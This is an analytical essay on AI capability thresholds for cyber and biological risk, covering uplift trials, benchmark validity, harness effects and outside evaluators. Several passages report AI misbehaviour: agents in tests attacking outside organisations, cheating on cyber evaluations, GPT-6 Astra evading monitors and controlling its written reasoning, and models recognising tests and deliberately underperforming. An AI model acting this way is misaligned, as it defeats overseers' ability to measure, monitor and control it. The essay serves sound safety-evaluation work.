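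A separate study by Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, had similar results. The firm timed ten professional security experts on cyber tasks and found that AI models' offensive capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models in the study succeeded half the time on tasks that took experts about three hours.

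The revisions change how large the safety margin needs to be. Over the nine months that the earlier example allowed for quarterly tests and a six-month response, the horizon would grow by a factor of 2.2 at AISI's November pace and 3.8 at its February pace. An alarm set at half the danger level leaves room for the horizon to double, which is almost enough by the November estimate but far too little by the February one.

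According to AISI, models gain cyber skills partly as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy, so a developer can't avoid this growth just by not teaching its models to hack. Any substantially improved general-purpose model therefore needs a cyber test, whatever its developer built it for.

### From a phrase to a pass rule

Many of these definitions depend on whether a model "can carry out a severe attack on a hardened target without help". The table specifies a test for this. Its numbers are illustrative and do not come from any company's framework.

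| Phrase | Test condition |
|---|---|
| "Severe attack" | The model gains control of every system the simulated organisation needs to operate |
| "Hardened target" | Five unpublished company networks with up-to-date software, standard monitoring and two professional defenders on duty; a skilled human team needs at least 200 working hours to succeed |
| "Without help" | The model receives a one-sentence goal and standard tools, with no human input afterwards |
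| "Can" | At least one confirmed success in 50 runs, ten on each network |
| Budget | $20,000 of computing per run |

One success in 50 is a much lower standard than the 80 percent reliability in the earlier research tripwire. A model that does research unreliably may waste more time than it saves, but an attacker can fail often and move on to another target. If the model's success rate were 5 percent, 50 independent runs would produce at least one success 92 percent of the time, while ten runs would do so only 40 percent. Meta sets a similar standard for Cyber 1, which requires one complete attack on a corporate-scale network within ten attempts, without setting off any alerts. With only one such network, Meta's test could easily miss a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time.

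Zero successes is also stronger evidence of a low success rate after 50 runs than after ten. At 95 percent confidence, zero successes in ten runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 26 percent, while zero in 50 puts the rate below 6 percent. However, runs on the same network tend to succeed or fail together, so a tester with money for more runs should add networks rather than repeat runs on the same ones.

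The budget is a little less than a human team might cost, since 200 hours of expert work at $150 an hour comes to $30,000. All 50 runs would cost at most $1 million in computing, which a frontier developer can easily afford. A government attacker could spend far more on one important target, so a threshold for that danger would need a larger budget. The tester should review the budget every year because the same money will buy more computing over time.

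Building the networks safely may be harder than paying for the runs. AISI found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so reviewers would have to confirm how the model achieved each success. The networks also need strong isolation. In 2026 agents in an OpenAI test attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, and AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own routine tests had acted against real people and organisations.

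The rule still depends on a judgement about harm. A model with a success rate just under 6 percent could pass as safe, yet someone who used it against 100 similar organisations might break into five or six. The alarm should therefore go off earlier, for example when a model first completes any of the five networks with the monitoring and defenders removed. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did roughly this on AISI's range in spring 2026, months before OpenAI declared Astra "Critical".

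### Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical". It had come to this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

The company immediately paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. These included isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection of the model's weights. It also began monitoring the model's reasoning and actions wherever Astra worked as an agent, including in training. OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1, after further tests.

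OpenAI released Astra on September 3 despite the designation. Its original framework, published in December 2023, had barred further development of a model that still rated "critical" after mitigation, but the current framework allowed the company to proceed once it judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

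To keep everyone else from using the restricted abilities, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added automated filters, and applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky. In tests of attempts to get around the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals alone would still not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The filters and account limits therefore have to stop many of the harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse.

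The evidence on whether Astra might attack without being asked is mixed. In a simulated cyber test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks, along with tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But on September 28, AISI reported that in its own simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks through the software supply chain more often than previous OpenAI models. The two tests presented different opportunities, so both results can be right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had already warned that not observing failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

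OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions after release and automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. However, the system card reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to, and that it can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could.

The "Critical" threshold was more useful for triggering a response than for judging when that response was sufficient. OpenAI acted on incomplete evidence and delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. But there was no published numerical standard for how strong the safeguards had to be, and OpenAI itself decided they were good enough, even though it wanted to release the model.

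### The same skill helps defenders

A model that finds unknown flaws is as useful to people who repair software as to those who attack it. Restricting this skill therefore hinders defensive work, a problem that mostly does not arise when restricting advice on biological weapons. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

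One response is to give trusted defenders access first. Meta plans to consider this for major software makers and widely used open-source projects if a model crosses its threshold. The Forum points out that applicants can fake credentials, trusted organisations can employ untrustworthy people, and checking everyone by hand takes too long. Smaller organisations may fail the checks because they lack the staff to complete them, although they often need the most help.

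Capability alone should set off the tripwire, and developers should consider the benefits to defenders when choosing the response. Meta does this, promising to study the effect on attackers and defenders once a model reaches its threshold. Some companies might prefer a threshold that counts only capabilities that help attackers more than defenders. But that balance depends on how quickly organisations install security patches and how many attackers there are, and testing the model can't measure either. A developer could also nearly always argue that its model did more good than harm.

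Restricted access also gives defenders only a limited head start. In mid-2026 AISI found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that open models may take longer to match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But if the gap held for Astra, similar abilities would be freely available between January and April 2027, and defenders would have until then to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit.

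## Thresholds for severe biological and chemical harm

A model can attack a practice network by itself, but making a biological or chemical weapon still takes physical work by people, so testers usually measure uplift, or how much the model helps people. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that successful biological attacks are extremely rare and that people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise. A model that supplied the expertise would remove one of the main obstacles.

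### Who gets the help, and compared with what

A model's measured uplift depends on the metric, the control group and the outcome. Suppose a model raises novices' chance of completing a hard laboratory project from 1 to 4 percent, and trained scientists' chance from 40 to 60 percent. The novices' uplift is larger as a ratio (4 times versus 1.5 times), but the scientists' is larger in percentage points (20 versus 3). The gain looks smaller if the control group has last year's models instead of a search engine. Testers also have to specify the outcome, because a model might greatly improve a novice's written plan without helping the novice carry it out.

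According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers agree on one basic threshold, which a model reaches when it significantly helps non-experts create biological threats compared with other resources. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second, higher threshold.

| Level | Who gets the help | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Making or obtaining a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and using it |
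| Anthropic, novel weapons (CB-2) | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes | The best AI models of 2023 | Designing and using a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, "High" | Novices with basic relevant training | Tools available in 2021 | Creating a known severe threat |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Experts, or nobody | Not stated | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without people |

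CB-2 is the most precise of the four. A model reaches it only if its help would let the team complete the whole project without recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, whom the team would otherwise have needed. CB-1 doesn't state a baseline for comparison, so it is unclear whether the threshold becomes harder to reach as ordinary search tools improve. Using a fixed year as the baseline avoids this problem, but nobody can recreate the internet of 2021 for a trial, so testers can only block AI tools and let the control group use today's internet.

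The duties also differ by level. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a "High" model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and requires such safeguards during development too for a "Critical" model. Anthropic plans to keep filters and access controls in place for CB-1 models. For CB-2 models, it plans to apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use.

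### A threshold that moved

Anthropic adopted the current wording of CB-2 on May 26, 2026. The earlier version covered models that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the new one covers only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce specialists. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic calls this a clarification, not a substantive change.

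In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card concluded that the company's Mythos 5 model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers if it ran without safeguards, but had not crossed CB-2. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August Risk Report likewise acknowledged that the company's models might significantly uplift the relevant attackers, but concluded that they had not crossed the threshold. The threshold's old wording, read literally, would probably have covered such a model.

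The new wording is easier to test because it specifies the team, the baseline and the severity. But a tripwire constrains a company much less if the company can raise it as its models approach it, even for good reasons. Anthropic could have kept the old wording as an alarm level and used the new one as the danger level.

### From exam questions to laboratory work

Questions that test a model's knowledge provide the weakest evidence, though it is the easiest to gather. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that designs tests for AI models, spent much of 2025 developing better ones. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes the aim as finding out whether a model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities, not just whether it knows biology.

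Troubleshooting tests are better, because much of the difficulty in laboratory work is finding out why something failed. The best known is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions written by specialists. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Guessing rarely works, since even four statements allow 16 combinations. The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22 percent.

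OpenAI used this test and three others to decide whether GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had reached "High". On three of the four, including the virology test, the pass mark is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. On the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Pass mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
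|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory methods | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is rarely written down) | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory methods | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate, and this decided the result of the tacit-knowledge test. Astra answered about 38 of the 60 questions correctly and refused about 16. If it had answered the refused questions as accurately as the rest, it would have scored 86 percent, so the cautious estimate probably did not create a false alarm. Testing a version of the model that does not refuse would be better than guessing its answers.

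Planning exercises come closer to real use because people have to work with the model. In one Anthropic trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and lists no other human uplift trial. With groups this small, one or two unusually able participants could change the result.

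A later virology trial at Anthropic found clearer gains. According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Participants helped by Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6, so their work was closer to succeeding but would presumably still have failed in practice.

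A laboratory trial with a harmless substitute provides the strongest evidence available because, unlike these tests, it requires people to do the physical work.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The study randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and also the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology answers. Everyone first received four hours of training in how to use AI.

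Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus, using a harmless one. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and the people who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

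Other results suggest that the models helped slightly. On the task of growing cells, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and the AI group's successes came about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them.

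The researchers later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have no effect or even lower the chance of success, although they put the probability of some benefit at about 86 percent. This analysis deserves less weight than the comparison they planned in advance, because they added it in response to how few people had completed the tasks.

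The participants' views suggest why high test scores did not lead to more success. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows physical technique better than text does. Over time, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models often gave wrong answers on one task, which a novice may not recognise as wrong.

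### Why the trial settles so little

The trial was too small for such difficult tasks. Its designers had expected 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the success rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Four successes in 77 are consistent with a true rate from about 1 to 13 percent. The trial therefore couldn't show whether these models were above or below Karnofsky's illustrative threshold of 10 percent, even for this partial stand-in.

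It is even weaker evidence about newer models. Developers have released several generations since, and users may have become better at getting help from models. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

The trial is also not evidence that newer models are dangerous. The mid-2025 models also did well on biology benchmarks but did not clearly help participants complete more work, so higher scores alone don't show that their successors would do better. Participants also had a stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Someone who completed all five tasks would still be a long way from making a weapon.

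The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. This warrants some caution, but the funders had no authority over the design. The researchers also registered the main outcome in advance and assessed the samples blind, which left little room to influence the result.

### Acting on doubt

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced safeguards before this evidence existed. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections. The model's *System card* explains that the company could not rule out significant help to novices after a range of tests, including planning trials and virology questions. The next month, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach "High" for biology. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could carry out tasks on a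 user's behalf, as "High". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, describes this as a precaution.

Hong and colleagues published their results about nine months after Anthropic activated its safeguards. If Anthropic had waited for this better evidence, Claude Opus 4 would have lacked those protections in the meantime, and the results would still not have settled the matter.

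The main criticism of the precautionary rule is that it rests on tests that barely distinguish between models any more. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, questioned whether Anthropic's tests supported its decision. Hong and colleagues cite their article when saying that such benchmarks miss the hands-on skill that laboratory work requires. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four "High" tests because models may have reached the top of the tests' useful range. If nearly every new model scores high, a developer that takes precautions whenever it cannot rule out danger will have to treat every later model as dangerous.

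This is a good argument against using question sets to justify a long pause, but a weaker one against filters. Filters can leave most uses of a model untouched and a company can loosen them later, so it needs less evidence to justify them. They can still limit legitimate use. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explains that the company's models give the general public high-level answers to sensitive biology questions and leave out practical detail. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Those filters would have affected even a student asking about ordinary cell biology.

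Precaution also achieves little if the safeguards aren't running. Anthropic argued in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its protections met its own standard. Yet The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not cover the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

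A developer should therefore activate filters when it can't rule out the capability, and pay for a laboratory trial to start soon afterwards. The rule should state which trial result would allow the developer to relax the filters. OpenAI comes close to this by acknowledging that wet-lab studies might change its conclusion about Astra, but it doesn't specify what the studies would have to find.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 article, argues that developers should define warning levels for partial evidence in advance, since they already add protections before deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. This would make it harder for a company to reinterpret a worrying result after seeing it.

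### The newest judgements

Developers now routinely place their best models at the lower level and below the higher one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 there in June 2026, calling this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. OpenAI reached the equivalent conclusion about a specialist biology model in its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* system card. In July, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and judged that it posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5.

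OpenAI used four tests, three of them new, to check whether Astra reached the "Critical" level. Each test measures how well a model predicts the results of biological experiments, and the new ones use unpublished data that the model is unlikely to have seen in training. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. These tests are a sensible replacement for saturated question sets, but they don't yet provide a fixed threshold because OpenAI expects to change their methods and thresholds as it learns more. OpenAI also uses biological tests as its indicator for chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. These tests might therefore miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry but average at biology.

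Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2 depends much more on expert opinion. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but finds the evidence thin. The evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that human participants in one automated design task had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it is. They also found no sign that an outside organisation had checked the chemical and biological results, although Anthropic had given outsiders access for some other risks.

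The conclusion is probably right, since critics who were looking for faults agreed with it. But it will be harder to defend with each stronger model, and SecureBio warns in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that biological capability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability. A working attack on a computer network is easy to recognise, but a panel of three experts may disagree about a model's biological capability.

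### What a limit evaluation would cost

A limit evaluation for novices would be a larger and tougher version of the trial by Hong and colleagues. Participants would get the developer's strongest model without its filters, thorough training in using it, and the best available tools. They would work on one connected project with a harmless stand-in. A control group would do the same project using only the internet.

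The trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. If they attended as many sessions as the original participants, together they would work about 95,000 hours. Paying them an assumed $25 an hour would cost $2.4 million. If the laboratory, staff and materials cost three times as much as the pay, the total would be about $9.5 million, roughly a seventh of the estimated computing cost of a training run with 10^26 operations. A six-month trial, matching the time available to Karnofsky's imagined novice, would cost about $31 million at the same pace. These figures are rough, but a leading developer could afford either version.

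Choosing the threshold would be harder. If 320 people used the model, a developer could show with 95 percent confidence that the success rate was below 10 percent only if at most 22 succeeded. But about 21 would succeed even if the model were no more useful than the internet was in the earlier trial, so a harmless model would often fail the test. The stand-in project should therefore be harder than the tasks Hong and colleagues used, or the threshold should be higher than 10 percent. Either choice is reasonable because the stand-in leaves out several obstacles to making a real weapon.

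A limit evaluation for novel weapons would instead need trained scientists to attempt a harmless design problem that normally requires a leading specialist, and a laboratory to check whether their designs worked. By Anthropic's definition, there may be only a few hundred such specialists, so finding enough of them to set the problems and provide a human comparison could be harder than funding the evaluation.

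Speed is a problem in both cases. Hong and colleagues published about six months after their last session, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models before the trial ended. A developer could run one large trial a year. Until the next one, the developer could apply a reassuring result to a newer model only if that model did no better on troubleshooting tests than the model in the trial, and the tests would have to be hard enough to show a difference. Recording how far each participant gets could also give an earlier warning, because a rise in the share of novices who reach the later steps would be visible well before many of them finished.

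## Whether a test result can be trusted

Every threshold so far relies on a score that reflects what a model can do. The score can be far too low if testers set the model up badly or the model holds back. Leaked questions and faulty grading also cause errors, sometimes making the score too high. Even an accurate score is of little use if it arrives after the model has been used internally for months.

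### One model, two scores

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model received two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of small puzzle games without instructions. The model must work out each game's rules and goal by playing, and it scores higher if it needs few moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for two harnesses, its word for the scaffold that connects a model to the test.

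| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its models. With this better memory, Astra did well at every level of effort, and its best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

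A tripwire should use the 99.9 percent score, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products and the lower score measures a handicapped version of the model. A trigger set at 80 percent would have gone off with only one of the two harnesses.

The headline of TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* raises a fair objection to treating the score as a measure of the model's intelligence, but harm comes from whatever system someone can run. The objection would matter more for a tripwire if the harness software contained hints about the games, but it manages the model's memory.

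The Standard harness is still the better choice for comparing models. TNW admits that its own coverage, like many other reports, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with a 7.8 percent score for GPT-5.6 Sol that came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness. A tripwire needs the best set-up available, but measuring the pace of progress requires keeping the set-up constant.

In July, OpenAI found that the official harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves once the record of moves grew long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

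OpenAI had good reason to investigate the low score, which had puzzled the company and made its model look weak. But a low score on a test for dangerous abilities lets the developer carry on as before, so the developer has little reason to look for a setting that would triple it. A tripwire should therefore require testers to use at least the settings and tools the developer uses in its own products, and to record what else they tried.

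Testers shouldn't run the real test with many set-ups and keep the best score, because some set-ups will do well by luck. In the earlier sample clause, a model sets off the alarm by completing 43 or more of 60 projects. A model with a true success rate of 60 percent would do this about 4 percent of the time. With five set-ups, the chance of at least one false alarm could reach 19 percent. Testers can avoid this by choosing the best set-up on practice tasks, as METR does, and using only that one on the real tasks.

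### Models that recognise a test or hold back

According to Rodriguez, safety testers found that Astra could tell it was in a test around half the time. A model that recognises a test may still do its best, so recognition alone does not make a capability score too low. It is a more immediate problem for tests of behaviour, such as whether a model stays within its instructions. Astra's clean record in a test that OpenAI based on the Hugging Face attack is less reassuring if the model often knows it is being tested.

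Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this effect with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Anti-scheming training cut the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent across the tests. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they recognised they were being tested, and they took fewer covert actions in those cases. Apollo and OpenAI couldn't rule out that this recognition explained part of the improvement.

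A capability tripwire fails when a model recognises the test and has a reason to do badly. Rodriguez reports that researchers have caught models deliberately underperforming after working out that a high score would prevent their deployment. As an invented example, suppose a model can complete 80 percent of the 60 research projects, but recognises half of them as tests and deliberately completes only 40 percent of those. It would complete 36 projects in total, too few to set off the alarm. No published result shows that Astra did anything like this on a capability test.

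Testers have good grounds to reject a score if the model's written reasoning reveals a plan to do badly. They learn much less from finding no such plan, because the text may leave out what matters. Rodriguez notes that Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it.

Developers' systems for monitoring their models also have gaps. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new weaknesses.

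A better check is to compare test results with the model's ordinary work. Developers already record how often agents complete tasks for their staff, and a model has less reason to treat those tasks as a test. If it regularly completes 30-hour projects for researchers but fails similar ones in the test, the test result is wrong. Testers should also be suspicious if it fails easy tasks but solves harder ones of the same kind. In either case, the result should count as invalid under the tripwire, as it would after too much cheating.

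### Testing before internal use

A model can be in use inside a company for months before the public sees it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in a reply reproduced by thezvi that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. He cites the delay as a costly safety measure that gave selected partners time to strengthen their cyber defences. The delay was a sensible way to protect the public from misuse, but it did not address risks from Anthropic's own use of the models.

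If developers test only at release, a delay like this adds to the time in which capability grows unnoticed. In the earlier example, four more months would lower the required alarm level from 34 hours to 17.

Some models may never reach a release test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes much of Anthropic's recent acceleration to unreleased models, which a rule that applied only at release would have missed. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment was not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, and these models are good evidence for its view.

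Developers' rules for using their own models internally remain weak. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, objects that the compliance framework Anthropic added alongside its scaling policy contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is reasonable in choosing safeguards, but much less so in deciding when to test. A developer should run at least the tests that take few resources before it first gives a new model to its researchers, and complete the full test before the model does substantial work on its successor.

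### Leaked questions and faulty grading

A tripwire can also go off for a harmless model. If the questions or answers have leaked into the training data, the model may score well by remembering them. It may also score well if the grader accepts wrong answers.

SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of programming ability, asks models to repair bugs from real software projects, then runs automated checks on each repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* covers OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the test. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. It also examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had checks that rejected correct repairs.

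Leaks raise the score, while checks that reject correct answers lower it. At least 82 problems were faulty, so a model that repaired every bug correctly might score only about 84 percent, and a tripwire set at 90 percent might never go off. A model that passed most of the faulty checks would probably have seen the expected repairs before. The same score could therefore understate one model's ability and overstate another's.

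Developers can reduce the risk of leaks by removing test questions from their training data, one of the precautions the Frontier Model Forum lists under data decontamination. Unpublished tasks are safer, because outsiders can't confirm that a developer removed everything. Several people should also attempt each task before models do, because a task is probably broken if no expert's answer passes the grader.

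A developer that suspects a false alarm should have to show it by testing the model on new tasks. If the model scores much lower on unpublished projects of equal difficulty, the first result probably came from a leak. The response to the alarm should continue until the developer has shown this. Otherwise, a developer could stop the response to any alarm by claiming that the questions had leaked.

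### Who should run the test

Testers need enough access to find a dangerous ability, enough independence to report it, and permission to publish what they find. No existing arrangement provides all three.

| Who measures | Access | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | None | Complete, including the choice to publish nothing |
| Invited reviewer | Whatever the developer shares for one review | Partial, since the developer chooses the reviewer | Own conclusions, usually without confidential details |
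| METR inside Anthropic | Similar to Anthropic's own risk staff | Partial | No company veto, but narrow redactions |
| Assessors inside OpenAI | Agreed separately for each project | Partial | Varies by assessor |
| Government institute | Has depended on voluntary agreements | No commercial stake in the result | Has published unfavourable findings |

Developers know their models best, and some disclose a good deal. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi praises Anthropic for voluntarily publishing alarming information in August, but says this praise assumes the company did not leave out the worst. The Frontier Model Forum recommends separating the staff who test a model from those who develop it. This helps, although both groups still work for a company that wants to release the model.

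A developer can also release a model without saying whether it ran safety tests. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025, the system card didn't mention any. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out that outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or kept the results private. Because anyone could download the model, DeepSeek could not have recalled it if a later test had produced a worrying result.

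Invited reviewers can correct a developer's case before the public relies on it. For a 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR saw both the full and the redacted drafts and obtained other non-public evidence. Both documents went through several revisions as a result (METR, 2025). In May 2026, METR published its original review of another Anthropic report alongside an updated one that covered changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what had changed (METR, 2026).

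METR relies on donations, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. A reviewer that depends on companies inviting it back has some reason to avoid a serious dispute with them, even if it never acts on that reason.

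Government institutes have no product to sell. In 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they published their finding that the model could be made to give answers its safeguards should have prevented. Britain's AISI has also published unfavourable results about Astra. The American institute worked under voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Institutes are probably the best choice for biological and cyber tests that draw on secret information, provided they can get access to the newest internal models as well as those close to release.

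### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

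Anthropic then gave METR better terms. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

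These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, which reviewed the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's August report, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Anthropic says it wants to build a working relationship with new evaluators first. That is understandable, but it gives the evaluator for one of the most dangerous capabilities the weakest right to warn the public.

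OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will place a team of six in the company for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. It will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
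- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This is much less access than an employee has. The evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to, and none of the projects includes checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. Their dispute with the company is a reason to treat that claim with some caution, but the published terms support it.

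An even bigger limitation for a tripwire is that these projects concern how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them, not whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Apollo's and Transluce's work could still show whether other test results can be trusted, for example by finding out whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert its safeguards.

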